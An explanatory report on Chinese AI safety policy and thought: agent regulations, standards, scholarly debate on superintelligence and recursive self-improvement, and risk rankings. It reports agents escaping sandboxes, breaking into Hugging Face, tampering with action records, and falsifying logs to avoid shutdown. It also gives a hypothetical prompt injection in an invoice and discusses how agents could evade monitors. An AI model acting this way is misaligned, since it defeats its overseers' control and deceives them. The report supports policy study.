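TC260 also proposed eight new standards in the report and gave six of them priority for the next one to two years. They include a basic security framework, which is first on the list, and standards for testing agents, connecting them, securing groups of agents that work together and classifying agents' uses by risk. The interest in groups looks well judged, since agents at OpenAI helped one another break out of a test in July.

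### The May 2026 policy

In May 2026 the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. The policy names "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to The Standard. The word "operational" suggests that the risk is an agent no longer working as its owner wishes, rather than a threat to humanity. A clear example would be an agent that keeps sending emails after its user has told it to stop.

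Under the policy, developers have to improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour. If an agent starts deleting records, for example, the developer must be able to detect and block the deletions to limit the damage, and needs a backup to restore the records already lost. Developers should also guard against poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and vulnerabilities.

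Under the policy, developers should also inform users about decisions that agents make on their own, and users should keep the final say. This protects users only if they are told before the agent acts, for example before it sells their shares.

Three powerful agencies are involved, which gives the policy more weight than a TC260 report. But a duty to "improve" an ability is hard to enforce, because a company that has improved a little can claim to have complied. The policy's effect will depend largely on whether the agencies turn these duties into tests that a product can fail.

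The industry has endorsed some of the same ideas. On 4 November CAICT and companies including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Ant Group launched a self-discipline pact for agents, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). The signatories promised to assess risks, monitor agents while they run and build in circuit breakers for abnormal behaviour. They also promised users final control over important matters, though not over everything an agent does. The pact is voluntary, and much of it is about making different companies' agents work together, which the signatories want for commercial reasons.

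### From registration to retirement in Framework 3.0

Framework 3.0, released in September, made agents central to TC260's thinking on loss of control. Its principle on preventing loss of control now begins with a call to address "prominent risks" such as agents whose behaviour gets out of control. Interviewed for China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law explained the new emphasis by saying that what an agent does in the virtual world now affects the real one. Wen added that regulators may follow the Framework when they oversee AI products.

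The Framework's practical part is a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents, longer than the other two appendices combined. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, compares the scheme to personnel management. An organisation gives each agent its own identity, grants it the fewest permissions it needs and has a person approve risky operations. When the agent is no longer in use, the organisation withdraws its credentials and ends any processes it left running. The Framework as a whole also emphasises monitoring. According to its box on cyberattacks, an agent's faulty reasoning can turn directly into real operations when limits on the model, isolation and real-time monitoring are too weak.

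Suppose a company wants an office agent to pay a supplier's invoice for 48,000 yuan.

The company registers the agent under the agent's own name and links it to the accounts department and one responsible employee, whose login it doesn't use. If a payment goes wrong, the bank records show whether the agent or the employee made it. Someone also has to answer for the mistake. In *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*, 李 (2026) reported for China Youth Daily that Yu Rui, a researcher at a police ministry institute, told a computing conference in October that an agent can't bear legal responsibility, which falls on the people, organisations and platforms behind it.

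Under **least privilege**, the agent may read the invoice folder and the list of orders, and it may prepare a transfer to a supplier the company already knows, but it can't add a new payee or open the salary records. The law firm Han Kun writes in an article on robots and agents that asking one to "complete a purchase" does not legally authorise it to pick any supplier, accept any price and pay. A working connection to the payment system makes the agent technically able to pay but doesn't authorise it to, so the company should write down what the agent is allowed to pay for.

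**Human approval.** The invoice contains a hidden instruction to use a different bank account. The agent follows it and prepares the transfer. Because the company treats payments as risky, a manager has to confirm this one. The screen shows that the account number doesn't match the one on the supplier's earlier invoices, so she rejects the transfer. This step works only if the manager reads the screen. If she has to approve 300 payments a day, she will probably click through them, and the company would do better to ask for approval less often.

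**Monitoring.** An agent told to pay an invoice might split the sum into five smaller transfers that don't need approval, or look for another employee's password. In the Framework, TC260 warns of this kind of rule-breaking in service of a legitimate task. A separate monitoring program could detect the five transfers and suspend the agent. That program has to be outside the agent's reach, since an agent that can edit its own records can also hide the attempt.

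**Retirement.** A year later, the company switches to another product. Its technicians cancel the old agent's credentials and stop every process it started. If they miss a scheduled task that still has a valid payment key, it could keep paying invoices that the new agent has already paid.

OhmyNews concludes that China now regards agents as actors inside an organisation rather than tools. This goes too far if it means that Chinese regulators give agents any standing of their own, because Yu puts all responsibility on the people behind them. The comparison with employees still helps a manager who has never thought about AI risk but knows what to do when an employee leaves.

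### Standards for identity and safety

China has already issued a national standard on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026. GB/Z marks a guiding technical document, which is weaker than even a recommended standard. Identity was a sensible place to start, since a company can't limit, monitor or retire an agent it can't tell apart from other programs. Yu wants identities that others can recognise, verify and trace. The same system would help the police find out who was behind an agent, so the state has reasons to want it that are unrelated to runaway AI.

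A mandatory national standard for agent safety would matter much more. Reuters reported in mid-September 2026 that China had begun drafting one, and Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. A draft must go through public comment and official approval before it becomes binding, and proposals can be dropped along the way, as TC260's advice on long-term risks was in 2024. A requirement that companies show in a test that they can stop an agent mid-task would be stricter than anything in the May policy, but a standard that covered only passwords and data leaks would add little protection against loss of control.

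### The Hugging Face intrusion and the regulator's response

In July 2026 OpenAI had about 1,200 agents work on ExploitGym, a collection of real software vulnerabilities that tests how well AI models can exploit them. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face incident* summarises the findings of OpenAI and two American research groups, METR and Redwood Research. When the agents couldn't solve tasks, they found ways out of their sandboxes, left each other notes, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. None of them alerted a human. At least a fifth showed an interest in tampering with records of their actions. OpenAI said the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

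The CAC responded publicly on 1 September, when senior official Wang Lihong called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes, get around safety boundaries and attack real production systems outside. The Standard's account doesn't mention OpenAI, but her description closely fits the July intrusion six weeks earlier. It is more specific than most official Chinese statements on loss of control. Framework 3.0 described the same behaviour two weeks later.

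Chinese state-led accounts on the social network Weibo promoted the hashtag "OpenAI lost control of its model" and another about Hugging Face seeking help from a Chinese model. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to analyse the attack after American models refused to process the details. ChinaTalk found that GLM-5.2 mostly helped investigate the attack afterwards, although many headlines credited it with the defence. Another Chinese text about the incident, translated by Sinocism, warned readers that their phones and computers could be the next target once an AI "breaks out of jail".

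Huang Wenhong, who works at a research institute under China's industry ministry, advised organisations to treat every agent as a potential insider threat, like a dishonest employee. Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, said that a human hacker gives up after a few hundred failures, while an agent can fail ten thousand times and needs to succeed only once. Zhou therefore wants fixed limits on an agent's running time, computing power, permissions and network access, and a circuit breaker that stops it at the first sign of abnormal behaviour.

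The problem has also appeared in a Chinese model. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a testing sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute, according to researchers cited by Reuters.

### Could these rules hold an agent that resists oversight?

A sceptic can argue that China has only applied ordinary cybersecurity to a new kind of software. Separate accounts, minimal permissions and approval for large payments are standard practice at careful companies. Western governments offer similar advice. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), for example, treats securing agents as a job for network defenders and urges them to adopt security controls. On this view, the Chinese rules would stop a common criminal or an agent that makes mistakes, but not a capable system that works against the people in charge of it.

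A paper by researchers at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, summarised by Concordia AI, supports this view. It found that agents which expected to be shut down falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. A company that relied on those logs would wrongly conclude that nothing was amiss. OpenAI's agents also escaped from isolated environments. Sandboxes and permission systems are software, and those agents had been assigned to break software.

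Ordinary controls can do more than the sceptic allows. A permission that the payment system enforces doesn't depend on the agent's goals. Without a valid key, an agent can't make a payment, whether it is trying to steal or has misread the invoice, unless it can break the system or trick someone into helping. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* similarly concludes from the incidents of 2026 that the danger of an autonomous system depends on its credentials, tools and network access as well as on the model.

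Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, gave an example of this at the October conference. One of his students asked an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data. 李 presents the story as proof that agents can cross boundaries despite isolation. It supports least privilege at least as well, since an agent with no access to the work computer could not have wiped it.

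The controls also suit the agents that exist now. Wei Tao, the chief security officer of Ant Group, said at the same conference that he never worries about how wicked an agent is, because agents are clever but childish and very easy to mislead. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, placed three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 of its loss-of-control scale in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). A United Nations scientific panel took the Hugging Face case more seriously, calling it "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI. Better monitoring might have limited the damage even in that case. AEI's *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company* argues that engineers watching the test in real time should have been able to stop it.

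The controls would therefore contain many misbehaving agents, including some that resist, but not an agent that can defeat the software around it. Stronger isolation and monitoring would raise the skill needed to escape, but no one knows how far these measures can keep up as models improve.

Another weakness is that most binding duties in China begin only when a company offers a service to the public. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened before release, during testing. The May policy is addressed to developers and might cover testing too, if the agencies choose to apply it inside laboratories. American law has a similar gap. AEI notes that the Hugging Face intrusion would not have had to be reported under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York.

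One speaker at the October conference went beyond ordinary cybersecurity and proposed "four no's" for AI. Under these rules, AI may plan but not rewrite its ultimate goals, improve itself but not approve its own evolution, use resources but not acquire more by itself, and use tools but not widen its own permissions. Companies can already enforce much of the last two rules with accounts and spending limits. The rule on self-improvement has no equivalent in office security. To follow it, a laboratory would need a person to approve each new version of a model that AI had helped to build, and that person would have to understand the changes well enough to know when to refuse. No regulator has adopted the proposal so far.

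## Chinese scholars on superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Chinese scholars were writing about self-improving machines at least eleven years before TC260 mentioned them in the preface to Framework 3.0. Their essays and papers are not binding, but they give reasons, which the state documents mostly lack. Most of these scholars think superintelligence is possible, but they disagree about how soon it could come and whether people should look forward to it.

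### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later narrowed the definition of recursive self-improvement. Under his definition, a model that becomes better at translation has improved recursively only if it also becomes better at improving itself.

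Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. AI systems can become as good as people at AI research.
2. Developers let these systems do most of the research that produces the next generation.
3. Each generation is better at research than the one before, so its successor arrives sooner.
4. Shortages of computing power, data, energy or new ideas do not stop the process until AI has far surpassed people.
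5. People cannot understand or correct the resulting system, and its goals may conflict with theirs.

The first four steps lead to an intelligence explosion, and the fifth makes it dangerous. Someone can therefore expect an explosion and welcome it, or fear superintelligence without expecting an explosion. Chinese scholars have taken both positions.

Whether AI self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how long each generation takes to develop. If the first takes 12 months and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, the second takes 6 months, the third takes 3, and any number of generations can be developed in less than 24 months. But if the remaining improvements are harder to find, so that every generation takes 12 months, progress continues at a steady pace without an explosion.

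Estimates of the effect vary widely. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, research based on interviews with AI researchers suggests that automation would speed up progress by a factor of 2 to 20. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a non-profit, has suggested that capabilities could increase a thousandfold in one year.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that AI agents, human engineers, automated tests and computing facilities can together form the loop, even without a program that rewrites its own code. This matters for some of the safeguards that Chinese scholars have proposed.

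### From a hopeful "superbrain" to a catastrophic default

In January 2015, Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, wrote an article for the newspaper China Reading Weekly (中华读书报) asking whether humans could make a "superbrain", a machine that matches or surpasses the human brain. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in the newsletter Logogram, reports that Huang saw no fundamental barrier to imitating the brain, either physically or in simulation. He added that machines have faster components, can run without rest, can cooperate in any number and can improve themselves recursively. Because technology was advancing exponentially, he expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them.

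Huang thought a superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humans and would help them overcome their physical limits, though he admitted that it might turn out to be a devil rather than an angel. His case is weakest where it links intelligence to good will, because a system could understand every human concern perfectly and still pursue a goal that ignores them all.

Huang's later statements are more worried but not entirely consistent. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing models larger than GPT-4. In 2025 he said that nobody should blunt a spear because it is too sharp, and that people should build stronger shields instead. According to the Logogram essay, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Huang chairs, has produced little safety research, so his statements have had little visible effect on its spending.

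Between these statements, Huang wrote a much darker paper with Gao Wen and five others. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) addressed AGI, meaning a system that can handle all kinds of intelligent tasks. It appeared in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering in June 2021, and one of the Academy's advisory projects funded the work.

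Liu and colleagues traced the danger to three sources: neural networks whose decisions people cannot explain, algorithms and hardware that fail in situations their designers did not foresee, and an "autonomous consciousness" that people cannot control. They described an intelligence explosion as part of the third. People can control the first version of a self-developing system, they wrote, but the system may then design the rules of its own evolution more efficiently than people could. Through recursive self-improvement, it would far exceed human understanding. They placed the critical point at the moment when a computer can design intelligence independently.

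The article borrows much of its analysis from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, including the idea of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI obeys people while it is weak and stops once it is strong. Liu and colleagues concluded that watching a system during early tests cannot show whether it will be reliable later.

They proposed safeguards for two stages. During research, developers should make models easier to interpret, write explicit limits on what a system may do, and run a separate monitoring mechanism that can interrupt it. Before AGI comes into use, developers should choose its motives and give it human values. They recognized that this would be difficult, because an AI with the goal of making people smile could either tell them a joke or stimulate their facial muscles.

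In their conclusion they wrote that if an intelligence explosion happens, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". They accepted the whole argument but thought good preparation could prevent the loss of control, so they advised humanity to design a "controlled intelligence explosion" by setting the right initial conditions. This is hard to reconcile with their own point about early tests, because if good behaviour at the start proves nothing, nobody can confirm that the initial conditions were right.

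The Logogram essay finds other confusions in the article. The article calls evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give AI human values, but soon afterwards calls reproducing the evolution of those values extremely difficult. It also uses "consciousness" to mean both efficient learning and a tendency to escape control.

The article is still good evidence that senior Chinese engineers discussed an intelligence explosion before ChatGPT existed. It also suggests that few of their peers did, since Liu and colleagues complained that Chinese researchers and companies paid more attention to developing AI than to AGI safety.

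### How to make a superintelligence safe

In a long 2018 essay, the philosopher Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, treated superintelligence as a threat to human existence and named several conditions for living with it safely and in peace. He separately discussed four near-term worries: dilemmas for self-driving cars, unemployment, estrangement between people, and AI weapons. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* summarised the essay for English readers.

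One condition is unlimited energy, for instance from extremely efficient solar power, so that humans and machines have no reason to fight over it. They could still fight over land or metals, or because the machine expected people to switch it off.

Zhao also wanted engineers to build in a kind of bomb that destroys an AI system if it tries to modify its own programming. This proposal interferes with self-improvement more directly than any of the other Chinese proposals. But a system could train a separate successor on other computers without setting off the bomb, because its own programming wouldn't change. A clever system might also disarm the bomb.

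Zhao's remaining condition is political. Ding reports that Zhao argued superintelligence requires a new politics based on tianxia (天下), "all under heaven", a classical Chinese idea of a world order that includes everyone, which Zhao is known for reviving. A single order would remove the pressure on states to build superintelligence before their rivals, but states have never created one. Zhao returned to AI in a short 2022 book, which Zhou reviewed in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*.

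Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wants safety to come before superintelligence. In February 2026 he explained why to a commentator of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) contains excerpts, which the Macau Post Daily reprinted. Zeng regards AGI as a tool but superintelligence as a life-like entity whose thoughts people might not understand. He says it could turn out "super-altruistic" or "super-malevolent", and that even a small difference between its goals and human values could lead to catastrophe because its abilities would magnify the error.

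Zeng's argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. The difficulty he describes comes from the system's capability, so it would be the same if superintelligence took fifty years to build. He concluded that it would be better to slow down a little and lay a solid foundation. Seven months later, Chinese state media ridiculed Americans who wanted to slow frontier AI. The party press evidently tolerates a Chinese scientist who recommends slowing down, at least when he presents it as a responsibility of all advanced countries.

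Zeng's technical argument concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce more of the kind people prefer. He expects this method to fail for superintelligence. It might fail, for example, if a model designed a drug that no chemist understood, because chemists could then only rate how convincing the explanation sounded. Zeng hopes instead that AI will develop empathy, altruism and moral intuition. People would still have to find out whether an AI had these qualities or had only learned to imitate them.

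Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory has proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve as fast as capability, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. The law is a useful slogan for promoting safety research, and the Logogram essay credits his laboratory with some of the best such research in China. But the law lacks a unit of measurement. Nobody knows how much safety research balances a given gain in mathematical ability, and a researcher can produce any angle by changing the scale of the graph.

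### The weak and the strong

Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, has compared many of these approaches. *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (Yang, 2025) distinguishes three concepts of risk: philosophers speak of an "existential problem", social scientists of "ontological risk" and natural scientists of "catastrophic risk".

An AI-designed pandemic that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe in the scientists' sense. If everyone stayed healthy but machines made all important decisions, there might be no catastrophe, yet human life would have changed fundamentally. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of change in how people exist "ontological risk" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Testing a model's knowledge of viruses can help assess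 the risk of a pandemic but reveals nothing about ontological risk.

Yang then assessed four scientific responses:

- The Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "scientist AI", meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Yang notes that many find this too idealistic.
- Superalignment means making an AI that is smarter than people follow human intentions. Yang thinks its logic is sound but finds a paradox in it.
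- Developers could feed models AI-generated data until their quality collapses, which would slow the arrival of superintelligence. Yang calls this controversial. It would also do nothing about a rival who kept using good data.
- Developers could use data distillation to make a superintelligence weaker.

The paradox is that a weaker supervisor would have to control a stronger system. Someone overseeing an AI today can read a short program and see whether it does what the user asked. A superintelligence might write ten million lines that no person could follow, and a supervisor who approved them would be trusting the system they were meant to check. One possible reply is that checking work is often easier than doing it. For example, people who could never solve a sudoku can check a completed one in a minute. Supervisors could also use weaker AI systems they already trust to check stronger ones.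 This reply works for tasks with clear answers, but not for questions like whether an economic plan is good for people.

Yang proposes that a superintelligence should treat humans as ends. If people order it to shut down, it should shut itself down without copying itself or talking them out of the order. The proposal describes the desired behaviour clearly but does not explain how to produce it. The paradox remains, because weaker beings would have to make a stronger one adopt the principle and keep it. Yang also mentions a "Gödel bomb", which seems to be the same sort of device as Zhao's self-destruct mechanism, and reports that its proposer has abandoned it.

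The Fudan report that Yang and colleagues released at the World AI Conference in July 2026 recommends contracts between humans and intelligent machines. An "Ethicist AI" would watch for ethical conflicts, suspend any it could not resolve and leave the decision to people. The report raises a strong objection to ordinary contracts, that a party may withdraw once it becomes powerful enough. Yang and colleagues hope to avoid this by basing contracts on something better than necessity, but a superintelligence would be powerful enough to withdraw. Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, where Yang is a researcher, announced his new book in *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). The notice includes a recommendation whose writer warns that all such strategies "may prove ineffective".

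In 《人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析》 (2025), an article in the journal Social Sciences in China, Yang also rejected the usual view that AI develops smoothly from narrow systems to general ones and then to superintelligence. He compared the process to a rock that has cracks but has not yet split. One crack opens when AI changes from a tool into an agent. If he is right, experience with today's tools may be a poor guide to superintelligence, even if it arrives slowly.

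### Sceptics

Many Chinese scholars reject arguments about superintelligence from the start because they do not believe that present AI is intelligent in the relevant sense. 《"强人工智能"将如何改变世界》, a 2016 essay on the website of the magazine People's Tribune, argues that AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten one of the world's best Go players, "learns" only metaphorically and has neither intentionality (thoughts that are about something) nor subjective experience. The essay says that such machines will not get out of control under present conditions, except in the way that aeroplanes, dams or nuclear power can, and that the real danger is that a few people will use them to harm the freedom and dignity of others.

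In 《从哲学角度探讨人工智能的理解问题和对人生的影响》, the Fudan philosopher Zhang Qingxiong starts from Descartes, for whom rational knowledge begins with something self-evident. An AI cannot be certain of its own consciousness in this way, so Zhang wonders whether its reasoning has any proper beginning.

These are serious questions about minds, but they do less to weaken the intelligence-explosion argument, which is about what machines can do. A program could design better computer chips without understanding anything in Zhang's sense, just as AlphaGo won without knowing that it was playing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need experiences to do so. The 2016 essay is also out of date where it assumes that machines outperform people only in limited areas, because 2026 systems are much more general than AlphaGo.

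Yuan Wei's 《人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？》 (2021) argues from a historical materialist standpoint that both the benefits and the risks of AI come from how people use it rather than from the technology itself, and that this use depends on how a society organises production. This explains a lot about unemployment and surveillance, but it would explain less about an agent that acts against the wishes of everyone involved, though competition between companies might explain why they released it too early.

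Other scholars doubt that AGI will arrive soon. In a survey of Chinese opinion, Liu and colleagues reported that Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, a founder of AI research in China, thought true AI was still very far off, and that the mathematician Xu Zongben expected autonomous intelligence to take several decades. They also cited the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua, who said that mainstream researchers did not regard AGI as a goal and should not pursue it. These statements date from 2018 and 2020 and cannot be taken to represent scientific opinion in 2026, because AI has since made progress that few people expected and Chinese companies now name AGI as their goal. Huang himself still put AGI about 20 years away in 2024.

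Despite his doubts about present systems, Zhang Bo told an internet conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that people had already lost control of robots. They had expected this to happen once robots became about as intelligent as humans, he said, but it had happened while machines were still rudimentary. He was referring to deepfakes and to neural networks that behave unpredictably. If he is right, loss of control can begin without superintelligence or self-improvement. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial interest in this message.

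The best recent objection concerns limits on growth. *从 AGI 到 ASI* (July 2026), a discussion note from ShanghaiTech University, reviews research by Google DeepMind and concludes that a single, sudden "intelligence explosion" is unlikely. It instead predicts a long series of breakthroughs driven by AI itself. Computing power and better algorithms push progress forward, while data shortages, physical limits on energy and difficulty with abstract thinking hold it back. The note accepts that AI will increasingly improve AI and disputes only how far the process can run without interruption. This forecast about speed offers only limited comfort, because a series of breakthroughs over ten years could still end in a system that nobody can control.

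In 《人工智能时代的人文主义》 (2019), Peking University philosopher Han Shuifa acknowledges that superintelligence could dominate, enslave or even eliminate humanity, but he remains hopeful because people increase their own intellectual abilities as they invent better machines. The usual argument, by contrast, treats human ability as fixed. Han's hope is reasonable if AI improves slowly, but much less so if a new generation of AI arrives every three months, since people change far more slowly than that.

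Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun of Xiamen University also expect coexistence, arguing from evolutionary theory and game theory that humans and intelligent machines could live together in harmony. They deny that systems like ChatGPT can become generally intelligent, but hold that the obstacles to AI are solvable in principle and that a machine could be conscious.

Some scholars dismiss talk of superintelligence as a new catchphrase or entertainment that the industry promotes through the media. Yang, who reports their view in 《超级智能与存在论难题的破解》 (2026), agrees that this publicity can do harm but thinks focusing on it distracts from the deeper question of what superintelligence would mean for human existence. The skeptics have a point about motives, since companies raise money by promising superintelligence, but the technology could still be dangerous even if companies exaggerate it.

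### AI 2027 in the Chinese media

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors released the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research, improves very quickly and surpasses humans within a few years. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, races against a Chinese one, DeepCent. AI exterminates humanity in one of the scenario's two endings.

Chinese writers were discussing the scenario within a day. The technology outlet 新智元 published a long article with a "doomsday timeline", which also appeared on two large news sites, Sina Finance and The Paper. The timeline included the technical events, such as an AI that learns to improve itself in June 2027, but left out everything about China. The article ended with critics who called the scenario unscientific. A writer on Tencent News called the scenario scaremongering but still worth reading, and also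 left out the US-China rivalry. A Weibo account affiliated with Peking University took the scenario seriously and called for a broader conversation about the future.

A discussion of the scenario on the question-and-answer site Zhihu drew over 155,000 views. Some users dismissed it as half science fiction or suspected that its authors wanted to influence American policy. Many objected to its portrayal of China as the enemy. One took it more seriously because Kokotajlo had made accurate predictions before. Audiences elsewhere were much smaller. A Bilibili video explaining the scenario in Chinese had 105 views, and one of the most complete retellings, which its author labelled science fiction, had 24.

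The omissions suggest that an intelligence explosion is an acceptable subject in China, but stories about Chinese spies and disloyal Chinese AI are not. The writers may have censored themselves, or editors may have made the cuts. The original website remained accessible in China without special software, so the authorities apparently saw no urgent need to block it. This evidence comes from a few items published in the scenario's first days, and it is a better guide to what editors consider safe than to what Chinese readers believe.

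In one of the more thoughtful responses, the blogger Liu Wei pointed out that shortages of energy and data could delay the scenario, and compared its dates with more cautious forecasts. A similar objection appeared in the ShanghaiTech note a year later. But Liu presented only the scenario's more alarming branch and left out the ending in which people keep some control.

### Recursive self-improvement as a goal

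By 2026 Chinese researchers were openly planning recursive self-improvement. In September, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions published "The Last AI Built by Humans", which sets out a five-stage roadmap for AI self-improvement (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*).

At the first stage, AI carries out an improvement procedure that human engineers designed. It might run 500 training experiments from a list and report which worked best. At the next stage, it chooses how to upgrade itself. Later, it decides what new information or experience it needs and keeps adapting after release. At the fifth stage, it continually refines the methods AI uses to improve AI, which is recursive self-improvement in Yudkowsky's strict sense. Improvements count only if they last beyond a single task and carry over to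 successor systems, so a chatbot that corrects its own answer does not qualify.

The researchers saw commercial reasons for this automation: it could make development faster and cheaper, and the first company to achieve it would gain an advantage. They gave no date for reaching the last stage, but expected software engineering to reach it more easily than robotics or scientific discovery. They also called for safeguards, such as verified test environments in which developers confirm that an update is safe before using it.

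Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* notes that the paper has not been peer reviewed and that its authors see serious obstacles. The loop would be pointless if testing each new model cost more than the improvement was worth. Results so far are modest. In one experiment earlier in 2026, a system called A-Evolve-Training slightly raised the test scores of a 30-billion-parameter language model over four rounds. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, called the idea of AI building ever better AI by itself "nonsense", because a system would also have to improve its hardware and test itself thoroughly in the real world. His objection is strong against an AI working entirely alone, but a loop that includes human technicians and ordinary chip factories could still speed up.

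Chinese companies are already working on AI systems that help train themselves. CNA reports that Z.ai promised about 60% of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising round to its next models and a "fully self-training system". MiniMax 2.7's developers said the model ran reinforcement-learning experiments and used the experience in its own learning. A shortage of computing power may slow this work. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, said that Chinese researchers get a lot out of scarce hardware but that the shortage still hampers them.

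A year earlier, at the World AI Conference in July 2025, Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, said that AI was already showing a capacity for self-improvement. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), he argued that once AI ran its own training, it would develop faster and could go beyond what people can predict and control. He also warned that companies or countries that rushed to deploy AI for a temporary advantage would probably weaken human oversight. Zheng thus accepted most of the argument, including the claim that the process has begun. TC260 made the same claim in Framework 3.0, four days after the roadmap paper went online.

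According to Concordia AI, the conference's safety forum in July 2026 also discussed recursive self-improvement, with speakers including Bengio, Zhou Bowen and the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan. Zhou's laboratory listed "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D" among the dangers to watch for in its 2025 risk framework, and a year later some of its researchers helped write a plan for autonomous AI research. The framework and the plan are consistent only if people can keep the research under control while handing more and more of it to AI. The roadmap's safeguards assume that testers can recognise a dangerous update, but this becomes harder as the system surpasses them. This is Yang's paradox, and it would appear well before superintelligence.

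### How many scientists share these views

The Logogram essay covers Huang, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo partly because they are among the most outspoken Chinese scientists on safety. The sample shows what prominent scientists may say in public, but not how many colleagues agree. It is also smaller than it looks, because Huang wrote the superbrain article and co-wrote the one on AGI. Philosophers add some breadth through the Fudan report, which twelve people wrote with advisers from Peking University, Renmin University and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. However, people who join a project on superintelligence are likely to find the subject important.

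Publication counts give only a rough idea of how much Chinese scholars study superintelligence. A reader of the Logogram essay searched the Map of Science, a tool from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that groups papers by subject, and found eight clusters of AI safety research in which Chinese papers made up more than 10% of the total. Their subjects included attacks that fool neural networks and methods for explaining a model's decisions, which have little to do with superintelligence. A count of Chinese-language papers on superintelligence itself would be much better evidence. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* noted a near absence of data-driven Western research on China's path towards general AI, especially research using Chinese-language sources, so foreigners may also have overlooked part of the debate.

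Experts can have several motives for speaking about AI safety. The Logogram essay considers it plausible that some want to join a global class of far-sighted thinkers, particularly those who took up the subject recently and say little of substance. The essay considers it unlikely that the experts mainly want to reassure foreigners, because most spoke in Chinese to Chinese audiences and did not publicize their remarks abroad.

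A few scholars can still matter if the leadership listens to them. Zheng briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, three months before his speech. It is not publicly known whether he warned its members about self-improving machines.

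## Think-tank and military assessments of the risks

Chinese ministries' think tanks advise officials on which dangers to deal with first. In November 2025, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published an unusually clear ranking that put loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the third of four priority groups. A senior researcher at CICIR, the think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, has given this danger more prominence but has not estimated its likelihood. China's diplomats have mostly discussed control over weapons.

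### CAICT's ranking of November 2025

CAICT published the ranking on 24 November 2025 in a 58-page report on AI safety. According to Concordia AI, the ranking weighs the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. The table shows the resulting groups. The scores from 1 to 5 are illustrative and do not come from CAICT, but multiplying them gives the same order as CAICT's ranking.

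| Priority | Risks in the group | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Serious harms that current systems already cause | 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | 2 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Medium-low | AGI that becomes self-aware or escapes control | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Low | Uses of AI still at the proof-of-concept stage | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

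CAICT gave no specific examples for the top group. The most likely candidate is AI-assisted hacking, because CAICT published its tests of 15 coding models at the same time. It warned that such models could make large, autonomous cyberattacks possible. Other advisers share this concern. According to Concordia AI, Han Honggui, a computer science dean at Beijing University of Technology, wrote in the Central Party School's newspaper that traditional defences are too slow and too dependent on fixed rules to keep up with AI-driven attacks.

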